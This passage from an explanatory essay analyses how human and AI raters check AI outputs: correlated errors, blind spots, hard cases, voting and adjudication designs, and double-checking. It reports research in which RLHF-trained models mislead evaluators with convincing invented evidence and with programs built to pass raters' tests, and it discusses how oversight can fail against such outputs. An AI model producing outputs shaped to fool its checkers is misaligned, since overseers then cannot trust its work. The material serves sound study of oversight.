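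Extra checks can do harm even when raters have no blind spots. Requiring another pass improves the accepted outputs only if the remaining defective outputs are less likely to pass than the remaining sound ones. In the beta example with a fixed 10% false reject rate, the two pass rates become equal at the fifteenth check, where the defect share reaches its minimum of about 0.5%. No number of checks can then reach the one-in-a-thousand target that five independent passes would meet.

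Han also gives an example in which raters pass 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average, both rates vary, and half of all answers are correct. The share of correct answers among those accepted rises from 69.0% after one pass to a peak of 78.7% after five, then falls to 62.3% after twenty. The formula that assumes independence predicts 98.2% after five and almost 100% after twenty. In the long run, the share depends on whether the answers that nearly every rater passes are mostly correct or mostly wrong, and the average rates don't determine that.

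Having the AI system try again whenever its output fails a check replaces the rejected outputs but leaves the defect share of accepted outputs at 1.86%. Each new attempt goes through the same checks, so an output with a blind-spot defect still passes all of them, and a sound output still passes all five only 59% of the time. Han suggests that false rejects only add time when the system can retry, but the formula for accepted outputs doesn't support this.

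### What correlation does to the best plan

The table gives the cost per output of several fixed plans at the example's prices, using the beta distribution for the two correlated cases.

| Plan | Independent mistakes | ρ = 0.3 on defective outputs only | ρ = 0.3 on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 2.15 | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| Two checks, both must pass | 1.71 | 2.02 | 1.90 |
| Three checks, all must pass | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
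| Four checks, at least three passes | 1.45 | 1.95 | 2.18 |
| Five checks, at least four passes | 1.52 | 2.04 | 2.26 |

If only the false accepts are correlated, three passes out of four is still the best fixed plan. But it accepts 18.3% of defects instead of 8.4%, and the three extra checks save 0.20 per output instead of 0.70, compared with a single check.

If the false rejects are correlated too, the best plan is to use two checks and require both to pass. Allowing one fail in four checks helped because a sound output that one rater wrongly rejected would usually pass the other three. When raters tend to wrongly reject the same sound outputs, this happens less often, and requiring three passes out of four rejects 10.4% of sound outputs instead of 5.2%. Requiring two passes out of two, by contrast, rejects fewer sound outputs than before, because some of the second rater's false rejects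 are outputs that the first has already rejected.

With the blind spots described above and independent false rejects, three out of four is again the best fixed plan, at a cost of 1.70. The blind-spot defects account for 0.50 of that, which no vote among these raters can reduce. A stopping rule doesn't help with these defects either, because the best uncapped rule for independent raters accepts after three straight passes, which a blind-spot defect always gets.

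### Estimating ρ from known defects

Two verdicts on each of a set of known defects are enough to estimate ρ. Suppose 300 defects each go to two raters. The raters give 180 passes in 600 verdicts, so the false accept rate is 30%. If the mistakes were independent, about 27 defects would get past both raters. If 46 do, then

ρ = (46/300 − 0.3²) / (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.30

With 300 defects, the margin of error is about ±0.12. One of Han's simulations had 4,000 defects and a true correlation of 0.30. Two verdicts per defect gave an estimate of 0.274, and three or more gave an almost exact estimate. The same calculation on outputs known to be sound gives the correlation of false rejects.

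Han would collect the verdicts by running one AI verifier several times on the same output. People remember what they decided the first time, so with human raters the verdicts should come from different members of the pool, working separately. The defects should come from the AI system whose work the raters will check. Defects from other sources may not include the errors that this system tends to make and these raters tend to pass. Han cites a 2025 study by Ken Tsui in which 14 AI models overlooked 64.5% of errors in their own work that they caught when the same errors came from elsewhere.

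Blind spots are much harder to measure than ρ. On average, 43 of 300 defects would get past both raters in the blind-spot example and 46 would in the beta example, a difference too small to detect. Yet after five required passes, the defect share is 1.86% and rising in the blind-spot example but 0.9% and falling in the beta example. Ten verdicts per defect would separate the two, because 30 defects would pass all ten times in the blind-spot example and only five or six would in the beta example.

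Even ten verdicts can't distinguish a defect that always passes from one that nearly always does. Han simulated two sets of defects, one in which 10% always passed and one in which 10% passed 97% of the time. With five verdicts per defect, the results looked almost identical, since a defect with a 97% pass rate gets five passes in a row 86% of the time. With 50 verdicts per defect, the difference was clear. At the example's prices, two verdicts on each of 300 defects cost 120, while 50 on each cost 3,000. Few organisations also have 50 raters who could all check the same output.

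A test also includes only defects that somebody has found. If the expert who supplies the known answers has the same blind spot as the raters, outputs with defects in that blind spot are either labelled as sound or left out of the test. The measured share of blind spots is then too low, however many verdicts the organisation buys.

### Nine AI judges and ten people

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured these correlations for nine AI models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On each of 1,000 items, an answer counted as right if it matched the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%.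 A simulation with independent mistakes predicted about 94%.

When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. Choosing models from different developers helped little. The average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between those from different ones, and the most correlated pair came from two rival companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Weighting the votes by accuracy barely helped, and the Dawid–Skene method, which assumes independent mistakes, lowered accuracy to 70.7%.

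Some of the supposed mistakes may be defensible readings, because the 100 people often disagreed among themselves. But the correlation was 0.44 in another test with more definite answers, where the models chose the better of two responses. The judges' shared mistakes also had little to do with which items people find hard. Kohli grouped the items by how much the human annotators disagreed and shuffled each judge's mistakes within each group. If human disagreement had explained the correlation, it would have stayed about the same after the shuffling, but it fell from 0.39 to 0.06.

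Larger panels of AI judges do no better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models were worth about two votes on the same kinds of task. When the aim was to reproduce the full spread of human answers instead of picking the right one, the same panel was worth between 2.3 and 3.8 human answers, so an effective number is hard to interpret without knowing what the verdicts are for. Replacing at most two members of a small panel could make it more accurate and more varied, even though the new models were individually weaker than the ones they replaced.

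Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) show in *SynthAVE* that a panel can make good decisions despite a low effective number of judges. They had seven models, with three prompts each, check product information at Amazon. The error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent ones. Yet an expert who audited 100 unanimous verdicts overturned none of them. That result is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%, and the audit covered only cases where the panel agreed with the label that the generating program had assigned. Even 3% is well below the 9.1% in Kohli's study, although the two panels had nearly the same error correlation.

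None of these panels consisted of people. For comparison, Kohli drew ten human answers at random for each item and estimated that they were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent answers, depending on the dataset, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.08 to 0.16. In the running example, with the beta distribution, correlations of that size would leave a defect share of 0.7% to 0.9% after three passes, about twice what it would be if the raters' mistakes were independent.

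The figure is likely to be higher for people who check AI outputs, for two reasons. First, the dataset recorded how many annotators chose each answer, and the estimate treats them as interchangeable, so it can't show whether particular people shared habits or training. Second, and more importantly, the majority's answer counted as correct, so when most annotators made the same mistake, the minority who avoided it were marked wrong. The comparison therefore favours people over AI judges and leaves out the shared mistakes that do the most damage.

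### Formulas from nuclear safety

Engineers who estimate the risk of accidents at nuclear plants have long had to account for related human mistakes with little data. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set out a method called the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Among other things, it covers how often a checker fails to notice another person's error. An analyst judges how closely two tasks are related and picks one of five levels of dependence. Each level has a formula that converts k, the chance of failing the second task when the tasks are unrelated, into the chance of failing it after a failure on the first. In the table, k is the example's 30% false accept rate.

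| Level of dependence | Chance of a second failure after a first | With k = 30% | Defects that get past both raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 30% | 9% |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 33.5% | 10% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 40% | 12% |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 65% | 19.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 30% |

All five have the form w + (1 − w)k, where w is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. For two raters with the same false accept rate, w equals ρ, so the correlation of 0.3 in the examples above lies between moderate and high dependence. The human figures derived from Kohli's estimates are near moderate.

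That agreement is not evidence for either set of numbers. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the values of w never had a documented basis. The handbook recommended revising them once data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park derive a formula for estimating w from counts of failures. To apply it to raters, we need the number of known defects that the first rater passed and the number of those that the second also passed. In the example of 300 defects, these are 90 and 46, so w = (46 − 90 × 0.3)/(90 × 0.7) = 0.30, the same as before.

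They tried the formula on students operating a simulated reactor. Their estimates of w for eight example pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on 12 to 16 trials with only one or two double failures, so one mistake more or less would change it a lot. The estimated dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions used different areas of the display, which fits the idea that shared information causes shared mistakes. But the same student performed both actions in each pair, and the mistakes of two raters who work separately may be much less dependent than those of one tired person.

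## Outputs that most raters misjudge

Condorcet's jury theorem also implies that if raters are each right only 40% of the time, the majority of a larger panel is wrong more often. Raters who are good overall can do just as badly on particular outputs. The rater in the example is right on 88% of all outputs and 70% of defective ones, but both figures are averages. A hard case is an output on which a typical rater does much worse than average and may be wrong more often than right.

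### What an average error rate hides

Suppose one defective output in five is a hard case that each rater passes 60% of the time, and each rater passes the other defects 22.5% of the time. The average false accept rate is still 30%, so a test that reports only averages can't distinguish this mix from the original example. A majority vote, however, accepts more of the defects in the mix:

| Raters | Every defect has a 30% chance of passing | Ordinary defects in the mix (22.5%) | Hard cases in the mix (60%) | All defects in the mix |
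|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 22.5% | 60% | 30% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 12.9% | 64.8% | 23.3% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 7.9% | 68.3% | 20.0% |
| 15 | 5.0% | 0.9% | 78.7% | 16.5% |
| Very many | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20% |

A majority vote of fifteen raters accepts 16.5% of the defects, three times what the raters' average error rate predicts, and nearly all of the accepted defects are hard cases. No other number of raters does better by majority vote on this mix of defects. With more than fifteen, there are almost no ordinary defects left to catch, and the majority accepts more of the hard ones.

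*Odds Law* proves the general result. Its theorem puts everything that raters share on an occasion, such as the difficulty of the output, into one factor and treats their mistakes as independent once that factor is fixed. Condorcet's theorem then applies to each output separately, and averaging over all outputs gives

majority error with very many raters = share of outputs on which a rater is right less than half the time

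(The formula assumes there is no output that raters judge correctly exactly half the time.) The paper calls this limit a voting floor. The name is slightly misleading because, in the table, fifteen raters get below it.

The average error rate and the error correlation together don't determine the floor. The first mix has an average error rate of 30% and a correlation of about 0.11. Both would be the same if half the defects had a 15% chance of passing and the other half 45%. Fifteen raters would accept about 17% of the defects in this second mix, much as in the first. But with 101 raters, the majority would accept 8% of defects in the second mix and 20% in the first. If every defect has less than a 50% chance of passing, the majority's error rate still falls toward zero as raters are added, and correlation only slows the fall.

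A stricter threshold lowers the floor if raters still pass hard cases less often than sound outputs. In the first mix, requiring three passes out of four lets through 12.5% of defects instead of the 8.4% calculated earlier, and the cost per output rises from 1.45 to 1.66. Hard cases make up a fifth of all defects but three quarters of the defects this plan accepts.

Majority voting by real raters also improves accuracy less than their average error rate predicts. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 people checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, with about 5.5 ratings per sentence. A single rating was right 75.1% of the time. If every rater had been that accurate on every sentence, and their mistakes had been independent, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The actual majority was right on 80.6% of sentences.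 Hard sentences are a likely reason, but some of the gap may come from the scoring, which counted ties as "inaccurate", or from mistakes in the reference labels, which also came from human raters.

### Giving each output a difficulty

The Dawid–Skene method estimates error rates for each rater but assumes that these are the same for all defective outputs. In 2009 the computer scientist Jacob Whitehill and colleagues proposed a model that also estimates how easy each item is to judge:

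P(right verdict) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ability × ease))

A rater with an ability of 1 is right 90% of the time on an item with an ease of 2.2 and 60% of the time on one with an ease of 0.4. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 99% and 69% of the time on the same items. The EM algorithm again uses only the verdicts, but now estimates each item's ease as well as each rater's ability. A mistake on an easy item lowers a rater's estimated ability more than a mistake on a hard one, which is fairer to raters who get harder items.

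As ease approaches zero, every rater's chance of a right verdict approaches 50%, but it never falls below 50% for a rater with positive ability. The model therefore covers outputs that reduce competent people to guessing, but not outputs that mislead them. The Rasch model, which examiners use to score tests, allows chances below 50% because it subtracts difficulty from ability instead of multiplying ability by ease. Under that model, a rater with an ability of 1 who faces a difficulty of 1.4 is right 1/(1 + e^0.4) of the time, or about 40%.

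Neither formula can identify misleading outputs from the verdicts alone. If 60% of raters pass an output, it may be a sound one that 40% misjudge or a defective one that 60% misjudge. The defect rate makes one explanation more probable, but only a known answer can show which is correct. A model in which raters are usually right always classifies such an output as sound.

### What a split vote finds

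Disagreement between raters is an efficient way to look for hard cases. Suppose five raters check each of 1,000 outputs, with the first mix of defects. They split three to two, in either direction, on about 109 outputs. Of these, a third are defective, and 11 or 12 are among the 20 hard cases. All five raters pass another 533 outputs, only one or two of which are defective. An expert who checked only the outputs with split votes would therefore find more than half of the hard cases with about a tenth of the work of checking all 1,000.

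The method works here because raters often split on a hard case with a 60% pass rate. If each rater passed hard cases 95% of the time, five raters would unanimously pass about 77% of them, or 15 or 16 of the 20, compared with 59% of sound outputs. The most misleading outputs would then look better than sound ones. The raters would split three to two on fewer than one of the 20 on average, so an expert who saw only those splits would hardly ever see a hard case.

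Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker and used disagreement between its runs to decide which sentences to give to people. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of usable runs that gave this verdict as its confidence. Across all sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and the human majority 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose 0.62 because it gave nearly the best result on the same set of sentences, so the gain on new ones may be smaller.

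By the same figures, this method misses more than half of the AI's mistakes. Mistakes were most frequent where the AI's confidence was low, but only about 111 of the roughly 236 mistakes were on the 280 doubtful sentences. The other 125 or so were on sentences where it was confident. To find those, someone has to recheck a random sample of the outputs on which everyone agrees. If hard cases pass 95% of the time, about 2.8% of the unanimously passed outputs are defective, so a sample of 100 would contain about three defective outputs.

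### More time and more research

Raters might misjudge hard cases simply because they hurry. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 hired freelancers in the United Kingdom plenty of time to answer 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, each with two possible answers. For each question, the freelancers first saw the answer of GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, and a notice that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes.

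GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The freelancers who received no further help were right 74% of the time after their research, about as often as if they had accepted every answer unread.

On average, the odds the freelancers gave to the correct option roughly doubled between reading the AI's answer and finishing their research. But the research also made them more confident in the AI's answer when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Many explained that they had looked for something to contradict the answer and took finding nothing as support. One reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

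Finding no contradiction is weak evidence when a rater doesn't know where one would appear. Someone without legal training can read about exceptions to the hearsay rule for 20 minutes and never learn that the relevant one doesn't apply. A second rater who runs the same searches will probably miss it too, so more verdicts of this kind would add little. Recchia and colleagues note that a judge would ideally not know which answer the AI favours. That can work for a question with two options, but a person reviewing a contract or a program has to see what the AI produced. The researchers also caution that the bias may be weaker where raters are experts or the material is easier to judge.

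### What experts find

Experts, the usual remedy for hard cases, can still be wrong at least half the time. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), specialists annotated correct and flawed solutions in several fields, and other experts then tried to separate the correct solutions from the flawed ones and to name the error in each flawed one. The table gives an F1 score for the first task, where 1 is perfect, and a percentage for the second.

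| Material | Correct or flawed (F1) | Named the actual error |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to difficult medical exam questions, one clinician | 0.55 | 34% |
| Sentences about surgery, majority of three clinicians | 0.94 | 85% |
| Sentences about contract and evidence law | 0.91 | 59% |
| Sentences about Lojban, one expert | 0.92 | 87% |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.89 | 60% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program by faulty reasoning | – | 26% |

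The clinician who judged the medical answers failed to name the real error in about two thirds of the flawed ones. The best AI model in the study named it in 80% of them. One clinician's results are weak evidence about clinicians in general, and the researchers had deliberately selected troublesome questions. An AI model also decided whether two descriptions of an error matched, which may have favoured some ways of writing. Still, the last row suggests that even skilled programmers often miss bad reasoning when its conclusion is right.

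The difference between the two columns matters for measuring error rates, because a rater can reject a defective output for an imaginary reason. The rater in the example fails 10% of sound outputs, always for imaginary reasons. If the same rater finds imaginary faults in defective outputs equally often, the rater fails 70% of defective outputs but finds the real defect in only about 67% of them.

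Asking raters for reasons also makes it possible to reject an answer over a single confirmed error instead of by majority vote. Suppose three raters each find the real error in 34% of flawed answers, independently, and pass the answer otherwise. A majority vote would reject only 27% of the flawed answers, while the single-error rule would reject 71%. On hard cases the minority is right more often than the majority, so a majority vote discards the most useful verdicts. The single-error rule works only if somebody can confirm an error once a rater has pointed to it, which is usually easy for a wrong dosage but hard for a doubtful inference.

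### Outputs shaped by approval

Training can make outputs that most raters misjudge more common. Developers often train AI systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs that people approve of, or that a program predicts they would approve of. If people overlook certain errors, RLHF can reward outputs that contain them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared how well people judged a model's outputs before and after RLHF. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long passage, and were shown an argument for the answer. In the other, 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program, and could write and run their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task, and the raters didn't know which model had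 produced each output.

| Task and training reward | False accept rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward based on general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly got better at the tasks. On the questions, training raised the false accept rate from below one half to above it. If the raters erred independently and all wrong answers were equally hard to spot, a majority of five would have accepted 33% of wrong answers before the first kind of training and 77% after it. Adding raters would have lowered that share for the original model and raised it for the trained one.

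The trained model's wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, but some of these programs passed every test the students wrote, and in those cases a tool for running tests helped little. Hurrying doesn't explain the change, because the readers used the full three minutes for both models and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds on average compared with 540.

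Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind these results and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They corrected the bugs in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that optimising for human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people. Wen and colleagues' figures still show how often people accepted a particular set of wrong outputs, but they are poor evidence that ordinary training produces such outputs. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems, for which they could be higher or lower.

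*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes the general argument without an experiment. The paper is about AI agents that do safety research, but its reasoning applies to any work that people find hard to judge. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so those that remain are mostly ones that reviewers miss. AI agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent testing whether another model is scheming names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested.

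To see how this concentration works, suppose the system starts with the first mix of defects, and after each round of training its outputs resemble those that a single rater passed in the previous round.

| Rounds of training | Defect rate | Hard cases among the defects | False accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 1 | 3.6% | 40% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 64% | 46.5% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 83% | 53.5% |

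After three rounds the average rater passes more than half of the remaining defects, so an organisation that still assumed a 30% false accept rate would trust each pass too much. But the defects have also become much rarer, so users of this system are better off than before. They would be worse off if raters passed hard cases more often than sound outputs. If raters passed 95% of hard cases and 90% of sound outputs, hard cases would rise from 2.0% to 2.5% of all outputs in three rounds. The main disagreement about Bowkis and colleagues' argument is therefore how much important work has defects that raters pass more often than sound outputs. They expect such defects in research whose conclusions nobody can safely test, and much less in work where a mistake soon shows up in use.

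### AI help for the raters

An AI assistant might point out errors that people miss. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people may defer to the assistant if it "spoon-feeds" them an answer with a persuasive explanation, which would remove the benefit of asking a person.

Recchia and colleagues' study of confirmation bias found no benefit from giving freelancers a list of six research questions, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. The half who received the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Experts reviewed the lists that accompanied GPT-4's wrong answers and judged that only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

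In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people chatted with a weaker model about difficult questions. They were right 69% of the time, while the model alone was right 75%. When people saw the model's arguments for both answers, they were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's accuracy.

In a more hopeful 2022 study, people who talked to a model beat both the model and unaided people. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed 399 of its conversations about factual questions and found that people did best when they hadn't questioned the model at all. They suggest that participants answered the questions they could and deferred to the model on the rest. (Longer conversations may also have been about harder questions.) If people know 40% of the answers and the model is right on 75% of the others, deferring in this way scores 85%, better than either is likely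 to do alone. But this strategy catches none of the model's mistakes on the hard questions, which people can't answer themselves.

Jain and colleagues compared ten forms of AI assistance for people checking facts. When raters saw the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only search results and selected quotations, they were more accurate on the sentences where the AI was unsure, and no less accurate when the AI was wrong. Combining these human verdicts with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences was 91.3% accurate, compared with 89.3% when people worked without help.

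As raters improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the forms of help that suggested an answer became harmful. An organisation that adopts such a tool should therefore keep comparing assisted and unassisted raters on outputs with known answers.

### Splitting the question or leaving it open

A rater who can't judge a whole report may be able to judge its parts. Suppose raters pass a certain flawed report 60% of the time, but a rater who sees only the flawed part, one of ten, passes it 20% of the time. Suppose also that raters wrongly fail 2% of sound parts. If every part must pass and the mistakes are independent, the flawed report passes 17% of the time. Raters wrongly reject about 18% of sound reports this way, compared with 10% when they check the whole report at once. *Odds Law* gives a bound that doesn't need independence. The chance of at least one mistake is no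 greater than the sum of the individual chances, which is 20% for the ten parts of a sound report.

Splitting an output into parts works only if the flaw lies within one part and is easier to see there. A report may contain ten correct sections and still contradict itself or count the same evidence twice. Bowkis and colleagues point out that both conditions can fail in research. Experts may still disagree about some parts, such as how relevant an experiment is to the conclusion. And when several parts depend on the same assumption, someone has to allow for that when combining the answers. They say splitting still helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but whether that holds for difficult research is an open question. They expect better training, clearer interfaces and structured discussion among reviewers to be useful but insufficient.

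The organisation can also refuse to decide and pass the output to somebody better qualified. *Odds Law* uses a rule named after the engineer C. K. Chow, which accepts an answer only if its chance of being wrong is below

cost of abstaining / cost of a wrong answer

If an expert who is always right costs 2 and accepting a defective output costs 50, an output should be accepted without the expert only if its chance of being defective is below 4%. The example also allows rejection, which costs 5 if the output is sound and has a lower expected cost than the expert once the chance of a defect exceeds 60%. An output with one pass and one fail has a 21% chance of being defective, so it should go to the expert. An output with one pass has a 3.6% chance and should be accepted if no further ordinary checks are available.

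Chow's rule needs the correct probability that each output is defective, and the formula for independent raters gets this wrong when some cases are hard. In the version where raters pass hard cases 95% of the time, the formula puts the chance that an output with five passes is defective at 0.05%, when the true chance is 2.8%. At the example's prices this error doesn't change the decision, because both figures are below the 4% limit for sending an output to the expert. If accepting a defective output cost 100 instead of 50, the limit would be 2%. All 547 unanimously passed outputs should then go to the expert, but an organisation that trusted the formula would send none.

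### Allowing for errors in unknown places

An organisation could look for a procedure that still works when people misjudge some of the hard cases, instead of trying to find those cases. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes one for debate, in which two AI systems argue about a question too large for a person to check. The person rules only on small questions that the argument depends on. Irving assumes that people answer at most a small share, ε, of such questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones.

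One debater, Alice, defends a claim, and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob may replace human answers with his own on up to a share ε of all questions. If both debate perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that survives the worst possible placement of the human errors. A conclusion that depends on a single human answer would fail, because Bob could reverse that answer, but one with several separate lines of support might survive. To enforce the limit, Irving suggests having a frozen copy of Bob decide which answers to reject, and testing it on random questions to check that it doesn't reject too many.

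The guarantee depends on which questions the error rate ε is measured on. People may misjudge only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but skilled debaters may steer the argument towards strange questions that people mostly get wrong. Irving acknowledges that a low error rate on ordinary questions would then provide no safety. Bowkis, Irving and colleagues describe the same danger when training removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves mainly those they miss.

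Wei Dai, a computer engineer who commented on the proposal, asked how anyone could choose ε. He didn't see how an experiment could measure the error share, since many important questions have no known answers to compare with the human ones. He also doubted that many true claims would survive. As an analogy, he replaced the human judge with an oracle that determines whether a computer program ever stops running. The answers that bear on any one program are a tiny share of all possible answers, so Bob might reverse every relevant one and stay within his limit.

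Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes produce better answers, and that these answers give some idea of ε if the distribution of questions is known. This method can't reveal errors that the better team also makes. He also suggested raising ε until the debates stop making useful progress, then lowering it a little. He admitted that this "isn't amazing", since it sets ε by how much protection the debates can have while still making useful progress, not by how often people are wrong.

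## Teams of human checkers

The plans so far treat raters as interchangeable voters, but most organisations give people roles. One person reviews the work and a second signs it off, a senior colleague settles disputes, or a lawyer and an engineer each examine their own part. Roles change how many checks an output needs and can change how carefully people look.

### Designs with two checkers

The table applies the example's error rates and prices to five designs, on the assumption that raters err independently and that a second checker who knows the first verdict isn't swayed by it. The adjudicator, a more expert rater who settles disagreements, is right on 95% of defective outputs and 95% of sound ones. Each adjudicator verdict costs 2, ten times as much as an ordinary check.

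| Design | Checks per output | Defective outputs accepted | Sound outputs rejected | Cost per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two blind checks in parallel, both must pass | 2.00 | 9% | 19% | 1.71 |
| Second checker sees the first verdict, both must pass | 2.00 | 9% | 19% | 1.71 |
| Second check only after a pass, both must pass | 1.84 | 9% | 19% | 1.67 |
| Second check only after a fail, one pass is enough | 1.16 | 51% | 1% | 2.83 |
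| Two blind checks, adjudicator settles disagreements | 2.20 | 11.1% | 1.9% | 1.45 |

Blind checkers don't know each other's verdicts, and the fixed two-check plan described earlier uses two of them. Checking in sequence gives the same decisions, but the organisation can skip the second check on the 16% of outputs that the first rater fails. That saves only 0.03 per output, and most outputs then wait for two checks in a row.

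When a second person checks only the outputs that the first person failed, the second check works like an appeal, since it can only overturn a rejection. This protects sound work but gives rejected defects another chance to get through. At the example's prices, an appeal system costs more per output than a single check, which costs 2.15. If rejecting a sound output also cost 50, the appeal system would cost 3.23 per output, compared with 6.20 for a single check.

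The two raters disagree on 42% of defective outputs and 18% of sound ones, or about a fifth of all outputs. An adjudicator decides these cases and gets 5% of them wrong. Even a perfect adjudicator could not catch the 9% of defects that both raters pass, because those outputs never reach the adjudicator. The total cost of 1.45 matches that of the best fixed plan of four ordinary checks, but letting that plan stop early lowers its cost to 1.29. The adjudicator would have to charge less than about 1.2 to beat the early-stopping version.

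The adjudicator's assumed 95% accuracy is probably optimistic, because outputs that split two raters tend to be harder than average. If the adjudicator is right on only 80% of them, the design costs 1.89, more than simply rejecting every output on which the raters disagree. An adjudicator who charges 2 must be right on about 86% of disputed outputs to be worth the fee. If the adjudicator is an ordinary rater, the design becomes a majority vote of three that stops early when the first two agree, and it costs 1.65.

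### A checker for each kind of defect

Suppose half of the defects in a set of reports are statistical errors and half are misstatements of the law. A statistician and a lawyer each check every report, but only for defects in their own field. Each misses 10% of those defects and all of the others, and wrongly fails 5% of sound reports. Each is a poor rater overall, missing 55% of all defects. But if a report must pass both checks, the pair accepts only 10% of defective reports and rejects 9.75% of sound ones. Their mistakes are negatively correlated, since one usually catches what the other misses. The cost is 1.34 per report, the lowest of any two-check design so far.

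A team of specialists needs a rule that rejects an output if any one of them fails it. If three specialists each check for a different kind of defect, a majority vote would accept almost every defective output, because only one of them is looking for any given defect.

Dividing the work also creates gaps. If a tenth of the defects are neither statistical nor legal, nobody looks for them, and the pair accepts 19% of all defects. The cost then rises to 1.79, which is higher than for two ordinary raters. One remedy is to tell each specialist to also report anything suspicious outside their field.

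### What the second checker knows

The table gives the informed second checker the same error rates as the blind one, which is accurate only if the first verdict doesn't influence the second checker. If the second checker repeats the first verdict half the time and judges independently otherwise, the pair accepts 19.5% of defects and rejects 14.5% of sound outputs, at a cost of 2.03.

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a drug before a patient receives it. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Johanna Westbrook and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Hospital rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses, but only 36 (1%) received an independent one. For another 92.5%, the check was "primed", meaning the first nurse shared information that could influence the second.

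Where the rules required a double check, the odds of an error were 11% lower with one, but the difference was not statistically significant (the 95% interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher). A useful benefit is therefore still possible, and 36 cases were too few to show much about independent checks. When nurses chose to do an optional double check, the odds of an error were 29% lower. That might be because they checked more deliberately, or because more careful nurses chose to check. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

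Other hospital studies don't settle the question. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, found 13 studies, three of them good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. Only three of the 13 explained whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices agreed that good studies are scarce, but argued in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously* that hospitals should keep using independent checks selectively. Both positions are consistent with the data because the review mostly covers a different practice from the selective independent checking that the Institute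 defends.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, calls primed checks "performative at best", but the nurses had understandable reasons for priming each other. They were short of time and had often checked the same drug for the same patient on earlier shifts. One nurse said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Someone reviewing the tenth version of an AI-written report may reason the same way, but an AI system can change a figure between versions without being asked.

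A laboratory experiment supports having checkers work independently. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people work in pairs for 32 minutes to spot misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. People also did better when they only had to match two pieces of information, as in checking a citation against a database, than when they had to analyse and combine several, which is much closer to judging whether an argument holds.

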